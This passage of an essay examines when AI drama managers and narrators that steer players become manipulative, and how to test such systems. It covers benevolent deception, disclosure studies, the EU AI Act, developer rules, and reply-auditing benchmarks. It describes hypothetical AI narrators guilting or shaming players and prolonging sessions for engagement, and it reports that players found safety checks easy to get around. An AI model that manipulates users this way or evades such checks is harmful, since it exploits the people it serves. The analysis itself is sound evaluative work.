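The vanished book is much harder to judge. Philosophers often distinguish changing someone's mind from changing their situation, as in an example from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit anyone the police bring. The man deceived the officer, but he got past the psychiatrist only by changing her situation. Claudia Mills would reserve the word "manipulation" for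 certain influences on the mind, so a manager that only moves objects around the village might not count as manipulative.

But moving objects can also change minds. Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. In an interactive story, the system has placed every object, so distinguishing between moving objects and changing minds isn't much help. It helps more to ask what the player ends up believing. A detective who finds no formula book concludes that the shop doesn't contain one, and within the fiction this is now true. This doesn't deceive the player about the story, just as a novelist who cuts a book from the second draft doesn't deceive the reader. The player's false belief is about the system, because they think the village they explored was already there. That does little harm to someone who glances at a shelf and moves on. But someone who spends an hour breaking into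 a room that the manager empties when they arrive has wasted that hour because of a false belief the manager encouraged.

A false choice deceives players without necessarily steering them. They still send the detective down the road they prefer, and are deceived only about what that decision achieves, so definitions of manipulation that require an effect on behavior would not count it. It would count if believing the choice matters keeps people playing longer than they otherwise would, or if the game charges them for the second road.

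The line about the crank is the worst because it gives the player no reason to leave the subject and works by making them feel foolish. The designer can't excuse it by pointing out that no wording is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument by noting that passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door just before it closes.

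### When a program chooses the method

Yu and Riedl's program chose lines by their predicted ratings and had no intention to embarrass anyone. If manipulation requires such an intention, the designer could claim that none took place. Philosophers have proposed several ways around this problem, and Michael Klenk's suits drama managers best. He considers influence manipulative when the influencer disregards whether it shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. A program that uses only predicted ratings fits this description, since it would treat a true warning and a sneer as interchangeable if players rated them alike.

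Another proposal is that the manipulation comes from designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. This seems right when the program chooses from a menu of prepared lines, because someone wrote the sneer and someone else decided the program should optimize ratings.

Carelessness is more dangerous with an AI narrator because it can produce manipulative dialogue that nobody wrote in advance. If a designer tells the narrator only to keep the player away from the recipe, it could have the apothecary sob that the detective is just like her cruel father, and the player might drop the subject out of guilt. The designer didn't ask for this, but the instructions didn't rule it out. Instructions should therefore limit the means as well as set the goal. It would be safer still to tell the narrator what to leave out of the text, since that doesn't require changing the player's mind.

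### What players agree to

Anyone who starts a murder mystery expects the author to mislead them. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists playing on emotions in drama and misdirection in games as manipulation that may not be wrong at all. If so, a fictional apothecary's lies about the killer need no excuse. Patricia Greenspan similarly argues that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and the terms between an author and an audience are unusually permissive.

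The audience has to know what kind of relationship it is in. Splinter's *Let's look to magicians to better understand technological deception* makes this point with stage magic. It is acceptable for magicians to deceive people partly because the costume, smoke and props signal that an entertaining deception is coming. The cover of a gamebook gives a similar signal. A chat window where the player asked for tax advice an hour ago gives a much weaker one, so an AI narrator may have to provide the signal itself.

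The protective purpose of steering is another argument for it. Few people would object to an interrogator manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But many would still see the manipulation as a moral reason against doing so, and would want the interrogator to use an honest method if one would work. In the apothecary's case, if a check on the text already keeps the recipe out of her lines, shaming the player into dropping the subject makes nobody safer, so the protective purpose doesn't justify it.

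The argument from consent is also weaker than it seems, because a player who agrees to let the author hide the killer hasn't thereby agreed to let the system covertly correct what they ask for. If the kindly village doctor turns out to be the murderer, a player he fooled has got what they came for. But suppose the doctor is innocent, and the system made him kindly because its records showed that this player drops a subject when someone is nice to them. That player could reasonably feel manipulated, even if the scene was charming.

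The same methods can serve much worse purposes. When the detective says good night, the apothecary might burst into tears and beg the detective not to leave her alone with the killer at large. That is a decent scene in a thriller, but a company might also write it to keep someone playing past midnight or to sell them an extra chapter. A player can't tell from the scene which purpose it serves, so agreeing in general to follow the story can't count as informed consent to both.

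Another objection is that steering is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. This hardly applies to the poison recipe, which the system withholds mainly to protect potential victims. It applies more to the ferrywoman's story, where the player may be speaking about their own despair and the system would be steering them for their own sake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The manipulation seems justified on balance, but it would have been better to help her another way. Renzo explains that something is still wrong with it because the friend cares about the woman's happiness but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

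Another option with the ferrywoman's player is to ask plainly whether the despair is their own. A moving speech by the old man on the jetty, written to keep the ferrywoman away from the river, should not replace that question. If the player won't answer and still seems to be in danger, an emotional appeal is easier to defend because the more respectful method has failed.

If people can remain autonomous while being manipulated, a player's free choice doesn't rule out manipulation, though designers sometimes cite that choice to defend steering. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually depends on its targets making their own choices and so doesn't destroy their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise presents a case that people can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, and that only experiments could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. These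 arguments challenge Susser and colleagues, who treat online manipulation as a harm to autonomy.

### Deception for the player's own good

*Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defends "benevolent deception", which is meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. It argues that the stigma around deception, though often deserved, has led researchers to focus on eliminating the malicious kind and ignore the helpful kind.

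Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* collects examples of deception from Adar's research and elsewhere. Some experimental rehabilitation robots under-report how much force patients are using so that they push past limits they have come to expect. A home for elderly people in Düsseldorf has a fake bus stop outside. Residents with dementia who set out for their old homes wait there until someone gently invites them back inside. Shim and Arkin (2016) also report benefits from a robot's well-meant deception in a study with elderly people.

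The bus stop closely resembles good redirection in a story. It gives someone who wants to go home something sensible to do about it, without dismissing the wish or forcing them back. But it is easy to defend because the alternative may be a police search, and because an explanation might not help someone with dementia for long. Most players could understand an explanation. Someone also comes to help the person at the bus stop, whereas a plot may keep a player's ferrywoman busy all night without anyone asking how the player is.

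A benevolent deception can easily favor the developer. When early electronic telephone exchanges in the 1960s made a switching error, they put the call through to a wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialed, hung up and tried again. This spared them an annoying message, but it also protected the phone system's reputation because customers blamed themselves. In a story, an apothecary who looks puzzled whenever the detective asks about doses has the same effect. The player assumes they phrased the question badly and tries again, while the system appears to have no limits.

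Critics also worry about power. The person who decides that a deception is kind usually doesn't have to live with its effects. *Pacific Standard* notes that the idea of benevolent deception seems to come from medicine, another field in which one side knows far more than the other. It adds that patients and users may resent the deception when they find out.

Adar and colleagues' definition doesn't quite fit the recipe, because it covers only the user and the developer. A player who wants a working method gains nothing from a lie about it, though strangers benefit. Protecting them is a good reason to withhold the recipe, but the system shouldn't present the lie as a favor to the player.

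### Does telling players spoil the effect?

Designers might still fear that disclosure would ruin the story. The best evidence comes from games that adjust their difficulty. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), Denisova and Cairns had 21 people play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice, for 20 minutes each time. They told the players that the game would adapt to their skill in one of the rounds, though it did so in neither. Players felt more immersed in the supposedly adaptive round, scoring about 120 against 112 on a questionnaire that runs from 31 to 155.

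This left open what happens when the game does adapt. *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2019) tested that with 120 people and a 90-second game about shooting zombie toys. Half the players had an ordinary timer, and the other half had one that ran faster or slower depending on how well they were doing. Within each half, a third of the players heard nothing about an adaptive timer, a third heard only that the timer adapted, and a third heard how it worked.

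Players who got the full explanation felt more immersed than those who were told nothing (p = 0.015), the opposite of what Denisova and Cairns expected. The adaptive timer also increased immersion, and the researchers found no sign that knowing about it weakened its effect (p = 0.879 for the interaction). In a second study, 60 people played a Halloween game for 20 minutes, and the informed players were still more immersed at the end.

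These results are evidence against the assumption that a manager has to stay secret to work, but they don't show that disclosure is harmless. The first study had 20 players in each of its six groups, so it could have missed a small drop in enjoyment from knowing about the timer. Denisova and Cairns also suggest that narrative games may differ from the games of skill they tested.

More importantly, the participants learned about an adaptive timer that gives weaker players extra time, which they generally considered fair, while the detective would learn that the system is going to withhold something. Denisova and Cairns suspect that hidden adaptation may seem "sneaky" in games that set out to change people's behavior, and steering players away from harm seems closer to changing their behavior than to giving them extra time.

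Players also use what they learn. Some who knew about the timer tried to stretch their time, and players who had heard only that the timer adapted scored an average of 408 points, compared with 336 for those who had heard nothing. A player who knows that hints lead away from the recipe may go in the opposite direction. This would weaken hints, but it shouldn't affect a limit the system enforces by checking each reply, because such a limit doesn't depend on the player not knowing about it.

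The placebo result suggests that disclosure carries its own risk, because players felt more immersed when they heard about a feature even if the game didn't have it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) found something similar outside games, in two experiments with 369 and 100 people who solved word puzzles. People who believed that an AI was adapting the task to help them expected to do better, and they still expected this afterwards, although no AI had helped anyone. A notice such as "This story looks out for you" might therefore reassure players whether or not any safeguard exists. Adding one would take almost no effort, and a false notice would manipulate players.

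### Rules against manipulation

The law prohibits only the most harmful cases. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same requirement of harm, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

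Removing a formula book from a fictional shop falls far below this threshold, as does the line about the crank. A character that keeps a despairing teenager talking through the night by warning that it will feel abandoned if they leave might well cross it. The Act therefore offers little guidance on a drama manager's ordinary choices, most of which are too minor for it to cover.

AI developers set a stricter standard for their own models. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and it lists psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. A limit on dangerous recipes is easier to defend if the company has published it, because a published limit is hardly a private agenda.

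Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It should treat discomfort about disclosing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. Operators, the businesses that build apps on Claude, can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. The honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so the apothecary can lie about where she was on the night of the murder. That exemption is for what a character says in the fiction, and it doesn't obviously extend to a system that uses the character to influence the real player through guilt.

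### Four practical tests

Since the definitions conflict, a designer needs tests that catch most of what worries their supporters. One is whether players had advance notice. It should be general enough to leave the plot intact, and it should separate steering for the story from steering for safety, because players have reason to treat them differently. Something like this would do:

> The narrator guides this story, and characters may mislead you. The story never includes things that would be dangerous outside it. You can ask the narrator about this at any time.

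Another test is whether the narrator answers truthfully when a player asks what the system is doing, though it needn't reveal how its checks work. This test also exposes methods that depend on a lie. If an honest answer to "Why did you describe that option so unpleasantly?" would embarrass the designer, the designer should change the description.

A player should also be able to stop the scene, choose another or close the program without losing their progress or having a character plead with them. In the recipe example, a player who dislikes the limit should be able to leave without penalty, but not to switch the limit off.

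The remaining test is whose interest the steering serves, which is easiest to see when the player's interest and the company's diverge. Suppose the ferrywoman's player is still typing at three in the morning. A manager protecting the player would let the boat reach the bank, bring the scene to a natural close and make it easy to stop. If a storm breaks over the river at that moment every night, it is probably there to raise the company's playing-time figures, not to protect the player. Designers can check for this by looking at what their system does when the safe choice would shorten the session.

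These tests work better against concealment and self-interest than against pressure. A designer could announce that the game steers players, admit it when asked, let anyone leave and aim only to keep strangers safe, and still write a line that calls the detective a crank for asking about the pots. The designer has to rule out such lines separately, by checking whether each one gives the player a reason or just makes them feel bad.

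## Testing a system that steers

Even after publishing an honest notice and deleting every sneering line, a designer may not know whether the system keeps the recipe out of the story or how much of the mystery it closes off in the process. Researchers test drama managers by simulating large numbers of stories, estimating how much work a manager saves its author, and watching people play. For AI narrators, they have added a second model that audits every reply. Nobody designed these methods to measure harm, but a test for harm could reuse many of their parts.

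### Ten criteria and an ambiguous score

Roberts and Isbell judge drama managers by ten criteria:

- **Speed:** players notice no delay while the manager decides.
- **Coordination:** the other characters work together to improve the player's experience.
- **Replayability:** repeated playthroughs differ but stay good.
- **Authorial control:** the author can influence what the player experiences.
- **Player autonomy:** players can pursue their own goals.
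- **Ease of authoring:** using a manager doesn't make a good story harder to write.
- **Adaptability:** the manager responds to the individual player.
- **Soundness:** designers can make verifiable claims about the whole system.
- **Invisibility:** the manager doesn't seem overly manipulative.
- **Measurability:** designers can measure how satisfied authors and players are.

A system gets one of three marks on each criterion: its design serves the criterion well, its designers didn't plan for it, or the result depends on how a game implements the design. Weyhrauch's search does badly on speed but well on measurability, because the author's formula gives every story a score. The version that learns its policy in advance does well on speed but badly on replayability. Roberts and Isbell call these judgments speculative because they concern what a design makes possible, not what authors have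 done with it.

They also explain why a disappointing test result is hard to interpret. Suppose players rate the village mystery no higher with a manager than without one. The writing may be so good, or so bad, that no manager could change much. The manager might have helped if the authoring tools had let the author express what she wanted. Or the manager may choose badly. Roberts and Isbell avoid the problem by assuming that the author has written a generally pleasing story.

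A safety test can't make that assumption. If a user gets the recipe, the apothecary's backstory may have prompted the question, the tools may have given the author no way to forbid a method, or the manager may have failed to enforce the ban. Testers can find the cause by changing one part at a time, running the same story under a different manager and a different story under the same manager. Testing the tools takes longer because several authors have to write with each one.

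Roberts and Isbell add that it isn't clear whether the author's experience or the player's should have priority. When a story includes a dangerous recipe, the person most at risk is someone else, so the author and player could both give excellent satisfaction scores to a system that endangers that person.

### Comparing managed and unmanaged stories

The oldest method needs no human players. Nelson and Mateas generated 10,000 random *Anchorhead* stories without a manager and 100 with one, scored them all with the author's formula and compared the two distributions. A successful manager shifts the whole distribution upward. They summarized the shift by reporting where the average managed story would rank among the unmanaged ones.

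By this measure, the sampling search reached the 97th percentile on *Tea for Three*, close to the 99th that Weyhrauch got from an exhaustive search, but only the 64th on *Anchorhead*. The average on *Anchorhead* was the same whether the simulated player followed hints or ignored them, so hints seem to have contributed very little.

On one subplot of *Anchorhead*, the median managed story ranked at the 50.5th percentile, almost exactly where it would have ranked if the manager had done nothing. This looked like a failure to reproduce Weyhrauch's result, but Nelson and colleagues later ran the search on Weyhrauch's own story and reached the 96th percentile, which showed that his result was sound but depended on the story he used.

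The search's performance also depended on how long it could run. The 2005 experiments gave it two seconds per decision. In 2008, Nelson and Mateas let it run for the minute or so that might pass between plot points. It then performed about as well as the TTD-MDP manager, even with the very large set of actions that had previously made it worse than no manager. A designer who had read only the first paper might have abandoned the search when the main problem was too little time.

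An average can also hide the stories that matter most. If the recipe appears in one story in 200, removing it will hardly change the average. On the *Anchorhead* subplot, unmanaged stories fell into three clusters of quality, and ordinary reinforcement learning almost eliminated the lowest one. That result is closer to what a safety test should look for than a higher average.

Detecting rare failures takes many more than 100 runs. If none of 100 independent runs produces the recipe, the true rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/100)). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to players who behave like the simulated one, and Weyhrauch's simulated player moves through the plot without pursuing any goal.

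A high score doesn't show how the manager achieved it, since the most coercive *Anchorhead* managers also scored well. Testers should report the number of interventions and the variety of stories alongside the score.

### What a manager saves its author

A drama manager may improve stories without being worth building, because an author might have achieved the same result with ordinary triggers. *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management* (Chen, Nelson and Mateas, 2009) proposes measuring authorial leverage, which is how much a tool helps an author create a good interactive experience relative to how complicated the tool is to use.

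The researchers tested this approach on *EMPath*, a small adventure game with 25 rooms, at most 10 plot points and 32 manager actions. They recorded 2,500 managed stories, which gave about 22,000 examples of a situation and the manager's response. They then trained a decision tree on these examples to imitate the manager. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no tests ending in an action, so it works like a trigger that an author could have written by hand.

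A tree with 17 nodes was short enough for an author to write but performed barely better than having no manager. The tree that came closest to the manager's performance had 70 nodes. One of its rules checks whether the player got a key before learning about it, whether the manager has already used either of two denials, and whether the player has given away a flute. An author would have to write many such rules for a very small game.

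Chen and colleagues then enlarged the game from 10 plot points to 18. With the drama manager, the author had to describe eight new plot points and 29 new actions, most of which take only a few lines. Updating the equivalent triggers would have taken hundreds of edits. The researchers also checked that the manager wasn't forcing everyone into one good story. In 50,000 simulated playthroughs, the tree that best imitated the manager produced more than 6,000 different stories, though the smallest tree, which steered less effectively, produced more than 14,000.

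These results support the claim that a manager saves work, but no author took part, and the trees show only how hard it is to copy this manager. A skilled author might find different, shorter rules that produce equally good stories.

The copies also made mistakes that the manager could not make. Some tried to cause events that had already happened, and some blocked an event the story needed without ever making it possible again. The copies had learned from examples of the manager's choices, without access to its constraints. A designer who trains a narrator on examples of safe redirection should expect similar mistakes and keep the constraint itself in the system.

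For safety, the leverage question is how many rules an author must write to keep the recipe out of every scene. A check on each reply needs only one rule, and an outsider can review it more easily.

### Watching people play

People notice things that simulated players cannot. Sharma and colleagues built a manager for *Anchorhead* that learns from earlier players. It stores each finished game as a case, made up of how the person played and how they rated the plot points. For a new player, it finds similar cases and predicts what this person will enjoy. It then scores possible futures with

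value = c × p + (1 − c) × a

Here p is the player's predicted interest, a is the score from the author's rules, and c is the system's confidence in its prediction. As c rises, the author's rules count less, and at c = 1 they have no effect. A ban on the recipe therefore could not safely be one of those rules.

Twenty-two people played twice, once with the manager and once without, in about 45 minutes. Half had the manager first, and nobody knew which game had the manager until they had finished both. A researcher watched each session and interviewed the player afterward.

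The nine people with little gaming experience seemed to benefit most. One of them, playing without a manager, wandered around the town for so long that he asked, "Can I quit the game?" Another player took the manager's hints for part of the story and understood their value only when he played without them. Experienced players found some hints "too obvious".

Two players reacted in opposite ways when the manager blocked an ending. One had disliked that ending in his first game, and when the manager blocked it in his second, he found another that he preferred. The other had already reached the blocked ending, so he knew it existed and felt manipulated. Asked whether he would play similar games again, he said, "Yes, if there are no deniers." (According to the published schedule, he met the manager in his first game, so one of these details must be wrong.) His complaint suggests that tests should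 include people who play more than once, since a first-time player may not know what the manager has removed.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the manager improved the experience, but they report no ratings that compare the two versions. Before each interview, the researcher told the player which game had the manager and explained what it had done. This may have encouraged polite answers about the manager, and the answers mixed how the game had felt with what the player thought after learning about the steering.

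Their player model worked less well. How people played barely correlated with what they enjoyed. The best predictor of enjoyment was the list of actions the manager had taken, with a correlation of only 0.26. The team takes this to mean that players whom the manager treated similarly had similar interests, but the manager's actions may also have shaped what people enjoyed.

A newer survey shows why a test needs more than one question about freedom. In *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced role-players tried an AI game master in which a separate model checks each typed action and either passes it on or rejects it with a reason. All nine had an action rejected, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. Yet six of the nine said their choices had little or no impact.

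Players can accept each limit and still find that their choices have little effect on the story. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this partly to a conflict between protecting the plot and adapting to players, and partly to giving the game master only a short record of recent events. Since all nine players used the same system, the survey can't separate these causes. Six of the nine also said the checks were fairly easy or easy to get around, so players' approval of a limit isn't evidence that it is hard to get around.

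### Auditing every reply

An AI narrator can contradict itself in any sentence, and people can't read thousands of long sessions to catch every mistake. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading with NCP-Bench, a benchmark that turns 100 film synopses into story worlds. Each world averages about 17 starting facts, 15 plot steps and 12 commitments, which are rules about the plot. A commitment can require something to stay true, one event to come before another, or the player to achieve a goal.

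A simulated player, which sees only what a real player would see, tries to rush the plot, accuse people without evidence or test what the world allows. After each reply, an auditing model checks whether the reply contradicts an established fact, breaks a commitment or fails to respond to what the player did. Any such conflict ends the run if a second check confirms it. Otherwise, play continues until the player achieves every goal or the session reaches 100 turns.

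The rule about responding to the player is especially useful for redirection. The narrator may block or redirect an action, but it must acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome. If a player asks an apothecary about doses, the narrator would probably pass by having her say that she never discusses her measures. It would fail if it described the weather instead.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six models by this measure, still had no conflicts after 20 turns in 42% of its runs. The last column below shows the number of runs in which the narrator ignored the player, divided by the total number of turns played.

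| Narrator | Average turns | Plot completed | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs in which it ignored the player | Ignored the player, per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 31% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 11% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 26% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 23% | 1.4 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 12% | 1.5 |
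| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 11% | 3.8 |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest but got the least far through the plot. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting very little happen, so measuring only how long it lasts would reward dull stories. GPT-5.2 also ignored players the most times in total, but it had more turns than the other models. Per turn, only GPT-4o-mini ignored players less often. Counting failures per turn also matters in safety testing, where a system that ends most sessions early has fewer chances to reveal a harmful recipe.

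Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini cut the share of runs with broken commitments from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Even measured per turn, ignoring the player became about twice as common. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory system summarized players' actions too loosely. A designer who measured only whether the narrator kept its plot rules would have seen a clear improvement and missed that the narrator ignored players more often.

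Difficult players explain only part of the problem. With a cooperative simulated player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but 81 of 100 runs still ended in a conflict. A human author narrating *Iron Man* showed that the task is possible, answering 19 disruptive actions without a conflict and bringing the player through all 13 plot steps. In the same world, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but completed only one step. This comparison covers only one author and one film.

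The auditor is fairly reliable, but scores depend on which model does the auditing. Experts who reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini disputed only four of the auditor's findings. However, when three different models audited that narrator, two found five conflict-free runs each and the third found none. Rankings from one auditor are therefore more trustworthy than any absolute score. The scores are also dated, because GPT-5.2 is from December 2025 and developers have released stronger models since.

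NCP-Bench doesn't measure harm, and an apothecary who recites a working recipe may not contradict anything in the story. But its format would let a tester add the commitment "no reply gives a method that would work outside the story" and end the run at the first breach. The auditor would then need to know which methods work, which is much harder than noticing a contradiction such as a locked door opening by itself.

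The checks don't work as well for the ferrywoman's case. A narrator that comforts her in character acknowledges the action and gets the facts right, so it passes every check even if it has failed to detect that the player is in despair.

### A combined test for the village

To test harm-avoiding redirection, researchers could run the same mystery with each manager and with no manager, keeping the text and language model the same. They would need five measurements.

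Testers would measure the rate of harmful outcomes by having people and simulated players try persistently to get the recipe. Experts would then read whole sessions, because a player can collect a method in pieces. To measure needless redirection, testers would use pairs of dark scenes that differ in one respect. In one scene, the apothecary confesses to the poisoning, and in the other she is also about to give the amounts. If the manager redirects both, it is reacting to the theme rather than the danger.

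To count the branches still reachable, testers would first have some people play without a manager and list the outcomes they tried to bring about, such as protecting the killer or framing the mayor. The testers would then remove any outcome that needs the recipe and have new players attempt the rest with the manager running. An outcome should count only if it changes something that matters.

Players would answer a questionnaire about perceived agency before anyone mentioned a manager. The testers would then show them each moment when the system steered the story, explain why it did, and ask whether the steering was fair and whether they would play again. This order avoids the problem with the *Anchorhead* interviews.

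Suppose a team compares two managers. One is a topic block, which changes the scene whenever anyone discusses how poison works. The other is a reply check, which lets the scene continue and removes working details from the text. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measurement | No manager | Topic block | Reply check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which determined testers got the recipe, out of 4,000 | 1,240 | 2 | 24 |
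| Harmless dark scenes redirected, out of 200 | 0 | 84 | 10 |
| Outcomes players could still reach, out of 20 | 20 | 9 | 18 |
| Average perceived agency, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Players who thought the steering fair once they knew about it | Not applicable | 38% | 81% |

The topic block is much safer, with one-twelfth as many leaks, but it gives players much less freedom. It interferes with 42% of harmless dark scenes and closes off 11 of the 20 outcomes. This barely shows in the questionnaire, because players object to losing an option, such as framing the mayor, only when they find out it existed.

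Combining the five results into one score would repeat the mistake of treating the recipe as a penalty, since a high enough score for freedom could offset any number of leaks. The team should set a maximum leak rate before the test. If the maximum is 2 per 1,000 attempts, the topic block passes, because its measured rate is 0.5 and, even by a cautious estimate, its true rate is below about 1.6. The reply check, at 6 per 1,000, fails even if players like it.

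Instead of releasing the topic block, the team can read the 24 failed sessions. It may find that in 20 of them the player wrote out a faulty recipe and the apothecary corrected it. After fixing her reactions, the team would need new testers with new approaches, because repeating the old attempts would show only that it had fixed the old failures. The team would need about 1,500 sessions without a leak to show that the repaired version met the limit.

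The right limit depends on how much harm the recipe could do and how many people will try to get it. With 10,000 determined attempts a year, the topic block would let the recipe through about five times and the original reply check about 60 times. Five leaks might be tolerable if the recipe only causes a stomach ache, but not if it could kill a village.

The case of the ferrywoman's player needs a separate test, since it would be wrong to recruit people in despair to test whether a narrator detects it. Clinicians could write sessions in which a player's own trouble shows through the character, and novelists could write equally sad scenes that are only fiction. The testers would count separately how often the narrator misses a player in trouble and how often it interrupts needlessly. Scripted despair may be easier to recognize than real despair, so a good result would be encouraging but not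 conclusive.

### How much existing studies cover

No published study appears to take all five measurements on the same system. Safety tests of chatbots, such as OpenAI's comparison of refusals with safe completions, measure dangerous replies, and tests of interactive stories measure what happens to the story, but neither kind measures both.

| Study | Harmful outcomes | Needless redirection | Reachable branches | Perceived agency | Reaction to explained steering |
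|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No | In interviews | Partly, in the same interviews |
| Berlaimont and colleagues | No | Partly, as players' views of rejections | No | One question about impact | Partly, since rejections came with reasons |
| Ma and colleagues | No | No | No, only progress along one plot | No | No |
| Clerc and colleagues | No | No | No, only accepted actions | No | No |

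The closest work is by Clerc and colleagues, who measured several competing goals on the same story and found that no manager did best on all of them. They stopped at about 100 sessions per manager, once each new session moved the running averages by less than 0.005. This stopping rule makes the averages look more precise than they are. Their results varied so much that an average for the author's intent could easily be off by 0.08, so the open and repair managers are effectively tied on that measure, where they differ by only 0.03. The repair manager's lead in robustness is too large to dismiss as noise.

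Their setup could support much of the combined test. The three managers already share one story and one record of its facts, so a team could add a simulated player that tries to obtain something dangerous and have experts read what it gets. The last two measurements would still need people.
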